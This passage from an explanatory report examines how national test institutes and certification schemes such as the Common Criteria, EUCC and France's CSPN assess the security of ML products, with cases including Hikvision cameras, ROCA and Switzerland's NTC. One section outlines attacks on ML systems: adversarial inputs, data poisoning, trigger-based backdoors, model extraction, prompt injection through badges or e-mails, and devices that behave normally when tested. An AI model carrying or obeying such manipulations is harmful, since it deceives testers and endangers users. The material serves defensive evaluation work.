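# National test institutes and the security certification of machine learning products

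## Testing, certification and what is different about machine learning products

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An ML product is one whose behaviour depends on a model learned in this way, and it includes the software and hardware around the model. Spam filters, chatbots and cameras that recognise faces are all ML products. Hospitals, banks and ministries buy them, but few of these buyers can check on their own whether an attacker could use the product to harm them, so other organisations do it. Some countries have a national test institute, which has a national mandate to examine the security of products and may be a state agency, a public laboratory or a non-profit association. In other countries, private laboratories do this work under a state licence, or a government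 body tests AI models with the developers' agreement.

Suppose a hospital wants to put a smart camera over the door of its drug storeroom. The camera photographs whoever stands there, a model compares the face with photographs of the staff, and the lock opens if the model finds a match. The manufacturer promises in its brochure that the product is secure.

### Testing, evaluation, certification and accreditation

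ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards bodies, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, a technician can test the camera by showing it a thousand strangers and counting how often the lock opens. The test produces a number but does not determine whether that number is good enough for a drug store.

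Evaluation is broader than testing. It is a technical examination of a product that ends in findings. An evaluator would run the test with the strangers, and also read the design documents, try to break into the camera over the hospital network, and write up what she found. An outside body that examines an AI model before its public release is carrying out a pre-deployment evaluation. The term is used mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

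Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, this body is a third party, which means it is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A manufacturer that vouches for its own camera is making a declaration, even if it does so through a consultant under its control. A hospital that tests the camera before buying it is a second party. A certifier also needs written requirements to certify against, such as a maximum rate of wrongly admitted strangers, whereas an evaluator can work without them and may find a flaw that nobody had thought to prohibit.

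According to the same standard, a certificate does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or other legal guarantee. If a thief empties the drug store, the camera's certificate alone does not give the hospital a claim.

Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. It does not cover the camera, which an accredited laboratory may never have examined. Most of these activities fall under conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets requirements set by law or by a standard. The maker may sometimes carry it out alone, but in other cases the law requires an outside body, which in the European Union can be a "notified body" that a member state has designated.

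Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers, because many certificates in this field cover a company's management. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that acts on physical equipment, such as a camera that controls a lock, states that a certificate under that standard does not certify the safety or security of the system in use. A manufacturer could therefore hold a genuine management certificate and still sell a camera that opens the lock for anyone wearing the right glasses. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which reports a self-assessment of a system that reads emotions from faces, also distinguishes organisational management from the assessment of a product.

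### Why buyers want an outside judgement

The case for certification starts from the fact that the seller usually knows more than the buyer. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, use George Akerlof's story of the used-car market to explain the problem. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. No owner of a good car will sell at the average value of $1,500, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. The market for security products works in much the same way. A buyer who cannot tell a good antivirus program from a bad one might as well pay $10 as $20, and the maker of the better program gets nothing for the extra work.

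If one camera manufacturer spent a year hardening its product and another spent the year on advertising, a hospital comparing their brochures could not tell which camera was more secure. An independent assessment would let the first manufacturer charge for that work.

Anderson and Moore point out that software is worse than used cars in one respect, because often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. This changes the certifier's job. The seller of a used car already knows its condition, and the buyer only needs a credible way to get that information from the seller. With the camera, someone may first have to find out how secure it is, which takes skill and time.

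*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of product attribute by whether outsiders can verify them. Outsiders can establish "credence attributes", such as the camera's error rate across different groups of people, but only through many observations or at great cost. "Potemkin attributes", named after the sham villages, stay hidden from outsiders altogether. For example, testing the camera cannot reveal whether the manufacturer checked where its training photographs came from. Security involves both kinds of attribute, so a certifier that sees only the finished product can judge only part of its security.

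Certification may also change what manufacturers do, because it lets them earn credit for good work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with such practices performed better. These are correlations from another field, and better-run companies may have been more likely to apply. Still, the findings are some evidence that certificates can reflect real differences in practice.

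Certification works only if buyers care about it. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a certificate if the hospital's purchasing rules never mention it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent AI certification, calls buyer indifference perhaps the most practical objection to its proposal. It treats certification as one of three layers: regulation sets the legal minimum, standards turn that minimum into technical specifications, and certifiers check products against the standards.

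### How a certificate becomes symbolic

According to Cihon and colleagues, a certificate can fail in two ways. The product may not meet the criteria, or it may meet them but the criteria do not achieve their purpose.

A certifier without expertise in machine learning could pass a product it has not properly tested. For example, a certifier with twenty years' experience of locks and network equipment could check a camera's passwords and encryption competently, but pass its face-recognition model because nobody on its staff knows how to attack one. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues judged that the European bodies expected to assess high-risk AI lacked both expertise and capacity in the subject, and warned that developers might obtain merely symbolic certificates as a result.

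The applicant can cause the second failure by meeting only the wording of the criteria. If they require the manufacturer to "test the model against manipulated images", the manufacturer can comply by running one old attack on ten photographs and filing the result, from which the hospital learns almost nothing. Criteria can also become outdated without any bad faith. The same paper gives the example of a rule that prescribes a particular training dataset, which may hold products back once a better dataset appears.

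Both failures are more likely when applicants choose and pay their certifier, because they can shop around for the easiest one. Anderson and Moore make this complaint about the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying ordinary IT products. They also cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those holding a certificate from one large vendor. Dubious companies had more use for the certificate than reputable ones did. The figures show that a badly run scheme can be worse than none, but they do not show that security certificates in general indicate bad products, since one vendor's website certificates are very different from a laboratory's examination of a camera.

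A case from spring 2026 is harder to interpret. LiteLLM sells software that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2, an accountants' report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, a certificate for information-security management. TechInformed reported that on March 24 two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software package, built to steal passwords and access keys, appeared on a public download site. They stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner in its own release process. Meanwhile, Delve, the compliance firm that had reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, faced an anonymous accusation that it issued fake reports. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors issue the final reports. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that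 the company would seek recertification through another firm and was looking for independent auditors.

A company with sound controls can still be harmed through a supplier, so the break-in does not prove that the certificates were meaningless. But the auditors had examined such controls, and anyone who took "certified" to mean that each new version was safe to install was mistaken.

The remedies in the literature are mostly sensible but expensive. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment, qualified assessors who gather evidence themselves instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and a real penalty for failing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes independence a core principle of audits at leading AI companies and asks for careful management of conflicts of interest. Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefers third parties for the same reason, and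 adds that few existing resources cover both how a developer built a system and what the system does. Certifiers also need technical competence, because one with no ties to the camera's manufacturer may still not know what a backdoor is.

### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard definitions. Five kinds of attack are relevant here.

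The most direct attack is to manipulate the input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for somebody else. Cruder methods are also common. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, some with masks or with videos of other people.

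In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples from which the model learns. Mislabelled photographs in a public collection of faces could make the camera less accurate for everyone, or cause it to misidentify one particular person.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in response to a trigger. In the textbook case, the trigger is a small square of white pixels. A door camera with such a backdoor would pass every ordinary test but open the door for anyone with a white sticker on their cap.

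Extraction means getting information out of the product. An attacker who sends many queries may learn how the model works, or find out whether a given person's photograph was among the training data. The attacker can also use knowledge of the model to build an imitation, and attacks developed on an imitation often succeed against the original.

Prompt injection affects products that contain a language model, a model that reads and writes text. The attack exploits the way the product joins untrusted text to the designer's instructions. If the camera came with an assistant that read visitors' badges and wrote the security log, a visitor could attack it by printing an instruction on his badge. Attackers can also plant the text in an e-mail or web page that the model will read later. Researchers have shown that a model inside an e-mail program could be made to forward messages to an attacker.

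These attacks enter at different places, so a tester must examine the training data, the model, the ordinary software around it, the hardware and any connected tools, such as the lock or the staff database. Skill in testing one of these layers does not carry over to the others. CYD Campus' *Security Testing and Expertise* (2026), a page from the Swiss government's Cyber-Defence Campus, describes testers who attempt break-ins, take products apart to see how they work and review security designs, on anything from Windows computers to drones. In AI systems, they are concerned with backdoors, insecure training data and unexpected behaviour.

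The hardware matters because manufacturers often compress a model to fit it onto a small device, storing its numbers at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Vassilev and colleagues report that compressed models inherit the weaknesses of the original and gain new ones. An attacker can even design a language model so that the full version looks harmless but the compressed one is harmful. Testing the full model on a laboratory's large computers therefore does not fully test the camera that runs the compressed version.

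### Three difficulties

Testers of ordinary software also face clever attackers and incomplete documents. Three other problems occur only in ML products, or are at least much worse in them.

Nobody can fully specify how a machine learning product should behave. A porter can follow the instruction "open for staff only", but no engineer can list every image that counts as a picture of the head pharmacist, which is why the camera uses machine learning in the first place. Testers therefore have no complete description to check the camera against and have to sample. Some certifiers use statistical testing, which yields an error rate under stated conditions. Someone must still decide what to require, because the aims conflict. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that resist manipulation better tend to be less accurate on normal inputs, so a camera that is harder to fool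 may lock out more nurses.

Each product update may bring a retrained model, and earlier test results apply only to the model that was tested. Ordinary software changes too, but a tester can compare two versions and read the lines that differ. A learned model consists of a great many numbers, and organisations may be unable to find a weakness by inspecting them, as they often can with published source code. Certification deals with changing products through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, in which the assessor repeats the assessment at intervals and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the manufacturer updates the camera monthly and the assessor comes once a year, the certificate will for most of the year be based on a version that is no longer in use.

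The last and most fundamental difficulty is that a product that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Mathematicians can prove some encryption methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used ML algorithms. Defences that seemed to work have often failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another group later broke thirteen defences, in each case by designing attacks for the particular defence. Some partial guarantees exist. For some images, one technique can certify that the answer will not change if the image changes by less than a fixed amount, but a pair of printed glasses may well exceed that amount. Backdoors could be an even harder problem, because theorists have described a kind that is provably undetectable, although its practicality remains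 unproven.

Testing is still useful. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can close off many routes of attack and make attacks require more effort than most attackers can or will put in. A drug store does not need a camera that can withstand every conceivable attacker. But the hospital should take a good result to mean only that certain people, with a certain amount of time and access, failed to break a certain version.

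### Secure access, and five questions

Governments have a broader interest in this than the hospital does. Secure access here means that a country's users can obtain critical ML-based technologies and rely on their security. The two parts are separate. A supplier or its government can withhold a technology, however good it is. Governments used export licences to restrict access to cryptography, for example, and largely gave up only in 2000, as Anderson and Moore recount. A country may also be able to buy every camera on the market without knowing which are safe.

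Testing mainly helps buyers judge whether they can rely on a product. Even an excellent laboratory cannot make a foreign company sell, and the flaws it finds may leave a careful buyer with fewer acceptable products. Testing helps supply indirectly at best, for instance when the findings give buyers the confidence to use a product they would otherwise have avoided.

How much any testing arrangement contributes depends on the answers to five questions:

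1. What is tested? It may be the whole camera, the model alone, or the company that makes them.
2. What is issued? A confidential list of flaws helps the manufacturer to repair them. A public report or a certificate can help a buyer to choose.
3. Who pays? A manufacturer that pays can look for a lenient examiner. State funding removes that temptation and may bring delay: under an early US scheme, government employees evaluated products at public expense, and Anderson and Moore write that the products were often unusably out of date by the end.
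4. Who does the work? People who can attack a learned model are not the same people who can attack a lock, and an institute may have to hire both.
5. What gives the tester access? It may be a purchase, a contract, a legal power or the developer's consent.

It is easy to overlook how much a tester's access to a product limits what the tester can find. Attackers who can only send inputs and observe outputs can still do considerable damage, and recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to fool a classifier. But to learn how a camera would fare against the strongest attacker, a tester needs the model itself and knowledge of how the manufacturer trained it. A laboratory can buy the camera in a shop without anyone's permission, but it then has no access to the model's internals. If the manufacturer consents, the laboratory may see the model and the training data, but only while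 that consent lasts.

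## How states certify ordinary IT products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The maker states its security claims and pays for the evaluation. A licensed private laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A scheme for ML products would probably inherit this arrangement and its weaknesses.

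### One camera, from claims to certificate

In 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision obtained a Norwegian certificate for two series of network cameras. The public report by SERTIT (2018), Norway's certification authority for IT security, covers the whole process.

Hikvision began by writing a Security Target, the document that sets out what a product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. The document also defines the "target of evaluation", the part of the product that the evaluators will examine, which in this case was the camera hardware with firmware version V5.5.60. Hikvision claimed that the cameras would check who was logging in, keep logs, protect the video against tampering and accept only genuine firmware updates. It assumed that all users were trustworthy, that the cameras were on an isolated local network, and that no attacker could connect a device to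 that network.

A maker can also adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products. Profiles make competing products comparable because their makers all have to meet the same requirements. Hikvision did not claim conformance to one, so evaluators measured its cameras against the company's own list.

The laboratory, Brightsight, first checked that the Security Target was a sound basis for an evaluation and then checked the cameras against it. Evaluators at this level read design documents and manuals, test a sample of the functions and look for vulnerabilities. Patel (2026), who evaluated network products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes such work in *SoK*. The evaluator unboxes the device, follows the maker's manual to set up the exact configuration under evaluation, and then mostly tries to make the device do things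 it should not allow. For example, the evaluator might present a deliberately broken digital certificate and check whether the device rejects it for the right reason. Sometimes the evaluator finds fewer encryption options than the Security Target lists, such as nine instead of twelve.

Brightsight sent its technical report to SERTIT, which had monitored the work. Such reports stay confidential. SERTIT then wrote the public report and issued a certificate valid for five years.

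The certificate covered one firmware version in one configuration. SERTIT warned that certification does not guarantee freedom from vulnerabilities, and that users must check whether new ones have been discovered. The certificate also rested on assumptions, including the Security Target's assumption that the local network was trusted. In *sec-certs*, a study from Masaryk University in Brno, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) infer from this that the evaluators probably did not test the network interface, and they cite the certificate as a warning. This inference may go too far, because the certification report lists intercepted video among the threats and a protected management connection among the certified functions. But a hospital that put the camera on the same network as its visitors' phones would certainly be outside the conditions of the certificate.

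### Assurance levels and recognition abroad

SERTIT certified the cameras at EAL2, the second of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. At higher levels, evaluators demand more evidence and examine it more closely, but the product does not necessarily have more security functions. An EAL4 certificate with narrow claims may therefore be less useful to a buyer than an EAL2 certificate with broad ones.

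The level also affects how strong an attacker the evaluators assume. In the profile-based evaluations that Patel knows best, evaluators search public sources for known flaws, then test whether an attacker of "basic" potential, with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, could exploit them. These evaluations do not require specialists to spend weeks on a break-in, though buyers who read "vulnerability analysis" may assume they do.

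The United States has dropped the evaluation assurance levels. Its scheme requires each product to match the protection profile for its category exactly, which makes products easier to compare but removes the option of a deeper examination. American agencies buying for national security systems need products with this certification.

More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. A ministry in one member state can therefore rely on a laboratory's work in another, which is probably the scheme's largest contribution to secure access, especially for countries without their own laboratories. Recognition generally stops at EAL2, except for certificates based on jointly developed profiles, though a smaller European agreement extended it to EAL4. Recognition also does not transfer liability. According to SERTIT's report, the other members accept no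 liability for SERTIT's judgements.

### Fees, duration and the French short evaluation

According to Janovsky and colleagues, an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years. Patel gives the same range but cites their study for it. The maker usually pays, and pays again if the laboratory has to repeat tests after a product change. It may also pay consultants to write the Security Target and the manuals. Some delays are outside the maker's control. For instance, evaluators need to know where a device's random numbers come from, but the source is often in another company's chip, and that company may refuse to document it.

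Small makers may be unable to afford certification. Makers that can afford it choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product, which gives the laboratory an incentive to pass it. The certification body's review is a check on this conflict of interest, but the reviewers work largely from the laboratory's own records.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, offers a shorter evaluation that leads to a certificate called the CSPN. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) sets the standard effort at 25 person-days within eight weeks, and adds ten days if essential security functions rely on cryptography. The total can be adjusted within a range of 15 to 60 days. The applicant hires and pays a laboratory licensed by ANSSI, and the rules do not set the price. At an assumed rate of €1,200 a day, a 35-day evaluation would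 cost €42,000, much less than a Common Criteria evaluation usually costs.

The fixed budget changes how the maker and the laboratory work together. In a Common Criteria evaluation, they may pass documents back and forth until the documents are good enough. In a CSPN evaluation, the applicant may not update the product, may not contact the evaluators unless the evaluators ask, and sees no results until ANSSI has validated them. ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) divides the work into five phases, in which evaluators check the security target, install the product, review its documentation, test whether the security functions work as described, and try to break those functions. The criteria follow EN 17640, the European standard for fixed-time evaluations.

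A CSPN certificate lasts three years, and the applicant decides whether ANSSI publishes the report. If someone discovers a vulnerability in the product, ANSSI can suspend the certificate. The applicant then has a month to propose a remedy and, if ANSSI accepts it, three months to carry it out.

ANSSI also refuses security targets that it considers misleading. One of its examples is a target that assumes the product sits in a secured room without network access and has only trusted users. Hikvision's 2018 assumptions of an isolated network and trustworthy users come fairly close. Evaluators with 25 days will miss things that a longer examination would find, but a buyer may gain more from an agency that rejects unrealistic assumptions than from several extra months of document review.

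### The European scheme

The European Union has replaced its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a single one, the EUCC. Certificates could first be issued under it in February 2025, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. atsec, a group that runs both laboratories and a certification body, reports in *One year of EUCC* that the old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EUCC is voluntary for manufacturers, though the laboratory company Applus+ expects that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may make it compulsory for some of them. By August 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74 certificates, several of them for smartcards and chips.

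The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body, which may be a private company, issues the certificate. While the certificate is valid, the maker must monitor the product and handle and disclose vulnerabilities.

Hikvision has used this scheme too. TrustCB's *Certification Report* (2026), dated May 15, covers a newer camera series, the iDS-2CD7x with firmware V5.9.22. TrustCB, a private Dutch company, certified the series at the "substantial" level, based on EAL3, and another private company, Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity, tested it. The Dutch state authorised TrustCB, as Security World Market's *Hikvision earns industry first EUCC certification for network cameras* reports, and left the decision on the product to it, whereas in Norway in 2018 a public authority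 issued the certificate itself. TrustCB's *Certificate* for the same firmware under the old Dutch scheme is recognised worldwide only up to EAL2, so the extra depth has little value outside Europe.

The rules are still changing. An amendment of December 2025 revised how the EUCC treats product series and updates to certified products. A proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law behind the scheme, followed in January 2026. According to *EUCC* (Viou, 2026), written by an employee of the security vendor Fortinet, the proposal aims to speed up the adoption and upkeep of certification schemes and to give certificates a greater role in showing compliance with other EU rules.

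### Known flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues made the largest attempt to test with data whether certificates correspond to security. Their software collected the public record of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, including more than 10,000 documents. It compared product names, makers and version numbers with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. The researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct.

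The software linked 362 of the certified products, about 7%, to at least one known vulnerability, and found 3,114 vulnerabilities in all. The 7% is not a failure rate, because only 684 certificates matched any product record in the database, and the absence of a known flaw means very little for the rest. More than half of the matched products had a vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high for certified products in general, because the database exists to record products with flaws. The study also ignored the boundaries of each evaluation, so it counted some flaws in parts that no evaluator had agreed to examine.

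About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, too late for the evaluators to have looked them up. The other 41% were already public. Some makers may have fixed these before the evaluation, but at least one issued an update three years after certification to repair three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued.

The researchers then asked whether products with more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if flaws become fewer or milder as the requirements rise. The correlation between assurance level and the number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between assurance level and the average severity of flaws was −0.28. Six of the nine individual requirements they studied, including independent testing and vulnerability analysis, had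 correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35.

Products that underwent more rigorous evaluation therefore tend to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The evaluation could be the cause, or careful companies could both write better software and apply for higher levels. The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show how much safer certified products are. It did find that the most common types of flaw in certified products resembled those in open-source software. Masaryk University still maintains the tool, which is now part of an EU-funded project.

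### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

Smartcards are missing from these statistics because their makers seldom report flaws to the American database. They undergo some of the most demanding evaluations, yet in 2017 researchers found a serious flaw in them.

An identity card can hold a private RSA key for signing documents and a matching public key that others use to check the signature. A software library in chips made by Infineon had a flaw, known as ROCA, in how it generated these keys. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one and sign in the cardholder's name. Evaluators had certified affected chips at high assurance levels, which are supposed to mean that a product resists even strong attackers.

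It would be harsh to blame the evaluators for missing a new piece of cryptanalysis, but other failures are harder to excuse. Patel recalls a certified device for entering card PINs that attackers could defeat by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

Estonia's identity cards contained the faulty library. On June 20, 2017, EU member states received a memo, based on a report from an affected Austrian company, that named two vulnerable products. The memo named a company that had built Infineon's chips into its own product, but not Infineon itself. Estonia's government did not learn that its cards were affected until the start of September, more than ten weeks after the memo. Municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online were then approaching.

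Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the flaw through the certificates. A card's certificate usually refers to the certificate of the chip inside it, so they could follow the references from the two products in the memo to two Infineon chips, and from those chips to more than a hundred other products. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, an expert would have had to recognise the library as the common element and start again from every chip that contained it. Once the researchers knew the library's version number, their tool linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those.

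The Estonian card's certificate came from ANSSI, so Estonia could rely on a French evaluation without repeating it. But when the flaw emerged, the certificates were useful only to someone who could work out how they were connected. The public documents can help with this. Researchers studying Minerva, another flaw in a certified card, used them to find a likely cause. A certified component offered both "secure" and "fast" functions, and the card's designers had apparently chosen the fast ones.

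### An ML product under the Common Criteria

If the maker of the hospital's door camera applied for a certificate, much of the established method would work. The laboratory could test the login, the logs, the casing and the encrypted connection to the staff database. It could also check that the camera accepts only updates signed by the maker, so that nobody can replace the face-recognition model with a backdoored copy after delivery. Evaluators already examine how a maker tracks versions and handles reported flaws, and they could extend this to model files and training data. Good records would help to trace a poisoned photograph later, but not to detect the poisoning.

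The maker could also leave face recognition out of the target of evaluation. ENISA's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x* lists three functions for the series certified in 2026: a management interface, video over the network and a security audit. It does not list image analysis. Such a certificate would leave the door camera's main function unexamined.

If the maker included the model, somebody would have to write requirements for it. Patel argues that profile-based evaluation depends on lists. A profile names the permitted encryption methods and key sizes, and the evaluator tries them one at a time. A learned model's behaviours can't be listed this way, and Patel finds it unclear what a profile should require of a classifier or how a laboratory should test it. A profile could set a maximum rate of wrongly admitted strangers, but that rate would cover only strangers who are not trying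 to fool the camera. Attacks on the model would fit better under vulnerability analysis, the most open-ended part of an evaluation. At the basic level, however, that analysis starts from published flaws in named components, and a newly trained model will not appear in any catalogue of these.

Under its 2023 rules for the CSPN, ANSSI does not certify technologies for which it has no established state of the art in evaluation. The rules exclude biometric authentication, which is the door camera's main function. They also exclude detection functions such as intrusion detection and file filtering, which evaluators consider only as possible ways into the product. ANSSI advises makers to assume that an attacker has already taken over such a function, to isolate it from the rest of the product, and to have the isolation evaluated. This advice is sensible for a virus scanner but does not help with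 the door camera, where the model's output opens the lock. The exclusion need not be permanent, since an applicant may pay a laboratory to develop an evaluation method for a new technology and submit it to ANSSI for approval.

Updates are the other obstacle. When a security patch appears, owners of ordinary certified products already have to choose between installing it, which means leaving the certified version, and keeping the certified version with a known flaw. Certification bodies can extend a certificate to a new version after a minor change, but a maker would probably struggle to show that retraining was minor when it may have altered every number in the model.

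Patel discusses two possible solutions, but no scheme can yet put either into practice. Certifiers could approve the process that produces new versions and examine samples of its output. Or they could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change, which for the door camera would probably mean certifying everything except the component that decides who gets in. Work on the problem has begun with how to maintain certificates, and Patel cites a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on keeping the evidence current while a learning system changes. It is still an open question what a certificate should require of the model.

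## The Swiss institute that tests but issues no certificates

The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) is a non-profit association in the Swiss canton of Zug. Its testers look for security flaws in digital products the country depends on, report them to the makers and publish many of the results. The NTC issues no certificates, so a hospital cannot ask bidders for one, though it can learn from the NTC that a product had serious flaws last year.

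### How the institute arose

In 2020, on the canton's initiative, Thomas Held and Raphael Reischuk led a group of experts who wrote a concept paper for an institute to test networked devices. The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) contributed a comparison with other countries. According to SATW's *Check the security of networked devices*, which summarises the paper, malware had received much attention and the supply chain too little. Someone can tamper with a device during chip design, assembly or transport to the shop. Testers will struggle to find the change, because a backdoor may become active only after delivery, and a manipulated device may detect that it is being tested and operate normally.

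The canton's government then asked its parliament for start-up money. Private firms already sold security tests, but no Swiss body had both the mandate and the capacity to examine components of power grids, hospitals and police networks on the country's behalf. In *Kantonsratsbeschluss betreffend Beitrag des Kantons Zug zur Unterstützung des Aufbaus* (2021), the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zug acknowledged these private tests but slightly overstated the gap, writing that Switzerland had no institution able to test the security of digital products and that buyers simply trusted what they bought.

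The project team surveyed operators of critical infrastructure in October 2020. About 85% of respondents needed security tests and were willing to hand them to the new institute. Three quarters expected the need to grow, and nobody expected it to shrink. These figures are encouraging, but saying in a survey that one would use a service is not a commitment to use it.

The founders set up the NTC as an association in December 2020, and it differs from the body the experts had in mind. They had proposed something like Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) or France's ANSSI, which authorise tests and leave much of the work to recognised laboratories. They had also thought of large technology companies as possible funders. The NTC employs its own testers alongside outside ones and accepts no funding stakes from makers or service providers. According to *M5*, a page from the Swiss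 Federal Office for Cybersecurity (BACS), the federal government's National Cyberstrategy makes the NTC responsible for increasing Switzerland's capacity to test digital products.

### Who asks for a test

The NTC works in three ways, which the Regierungsrat's *Kantonsratsbeschluss betreffend Finanzierung einer langfristigen Forschungszusammenarbeit in den Bereichen Cybersicherheit* (2025) describes.

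Operators of critical infrastructure, public authorities, the police and the army can commission a test from the NTC when they need an especially independent one. In an early commission for BACS, the NTC examined the Swiss COVID-19 certificate system shortly before the system's national launch on June 7, 2021, and then checked the regular updates. BACS also invited outside experts and members of the public to test the system from May 31.

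Several users of one product can also share a test. If ten hospitals use the same door camera, they can have the NTC examine it once and all receive the findings.

The NTC uses its own funds to test products that others neglect because no law requires a test, nobody would profit from one, or nobody is clearly responsible. Zuber gives the institute's motto as "We test what is otherwise not tested" in its slide deck *Security in Open Source*.

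The motto also reflects principles that the Regierungsrat set out in 2021, which bar the NTC from competing with private firms for tests the market already offers. The NTC does not certify products against national or international standards, because private providers do that. If it takes on a job that a Swiss security firm could do, such as an ordinary penetration test (an attempted break-in), it must charge the market price. It also refuses tests that a maker or dealer wants for sales promotion, so the door camera's maker could not order a test for its brochure, though the hospital could commission one.

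Read strictly, the rule against competition would leave the NTC with little to do, since private firms will test almost anything for a paying customer. In practice, the institute seems to ask only whether anyone is already testing the product. The rule could still become awkward if Swiss firms began selling security tests of chatbots to banks. The NTC would then have to charge the banks the full market price or leave the work to those firms, even if its own testers needed the practice.

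### TYPO3 and QGIS, from selection to repair

The concept paper recommended choosing products by how much damage they would cause if they failed or someone manipulated them. A product that is harmless on its own can still qualify. SATW gives the example of air conditioners and heaters, which could threaten a whole region's power supply if an attacker controlled enough of them at once.

The NTC and BACS chose open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve, for a pilot that ran from November 2024 to June 2025. BACS's *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025) cites a study by Bern University of Applied Sciences in which 97% of organisations in administration, education, health care and industry used such software somewhere. Many people could check the code, but often nobody does so systematically. Security officers from the federal government,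 the cantons and the communes helped choose TYPO3, which runs websites, and QGIS, which handles maps and other spatial data. Both are common in public administration.

Each NTC test begins with a specification, which records the questions the testers must answer. They may look only for known flaws, or they may look for anything suspicious, and the parties can widen the specification during the test. Under the 2021 rules, the testers typically review whatever source code and settings they can access, and analyse the software, firmware and hardware from outside. They log every step. With open-source software they have all the code, which is a considerable advantage over most commercial products.

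In the pilot, the NTC's testers found fourteen vulnerabilities. The TYPO3 core had two, both of low severity. TYPO3's extensions, which add functions to a website, had six: one critical, one high, three medium and one low. The QGIS server had one, of low severity, and the QGIS web client had five, two of them of high severity.

All four of the critical or high-severity flaws were in extensions or in the web client. An office that read only about the two minor flaws in TYPO3's core might feel safe while running the extension with the critical flaw. Buyers of Hikvision's certified cameras had the same problem.

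BACS then coordinated the disclosure, a procedure in which the finder tells the developers about a flaw in confidence, gives them time to repair it and then publishes the details. The developers repaired all the relevant flaws within the 90 days they had. The test reports are public, and the technical details are also in the NTC's Vulnerability Hub, an online list of its findings. When no other issuer is responsible, BACS can give a vulnerability an official number in the international CVE catalogue. These numbers let administrators match a flaw to the version they run. BACS has held this role since September 2021, according to its *CVE records*.

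The 2021 rules were more restrictive about who could receive information about a flaw. The NTC was to report a serious flaw, with a working demonstration of the attack, immediately and only to the maker. A customer would learn that the flaw existed and how to protect itself, but not how to exploit it. The testers would also report the most serious flaws directly to BACS. This keeps details of the attack from people who do not need them, but it works only if the maker acts.

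BACS describes the participants' response to the pilot as overwhelmingly positive. The repairs are better evidence of the pilot's value than this response, since every TYPO3 and QGIS user worldwide can install them. The pilot does not show how many flaws remain. In October 2025, BACS was still looking for a way to support and finance such tests in the long term.

### Hospital information systems

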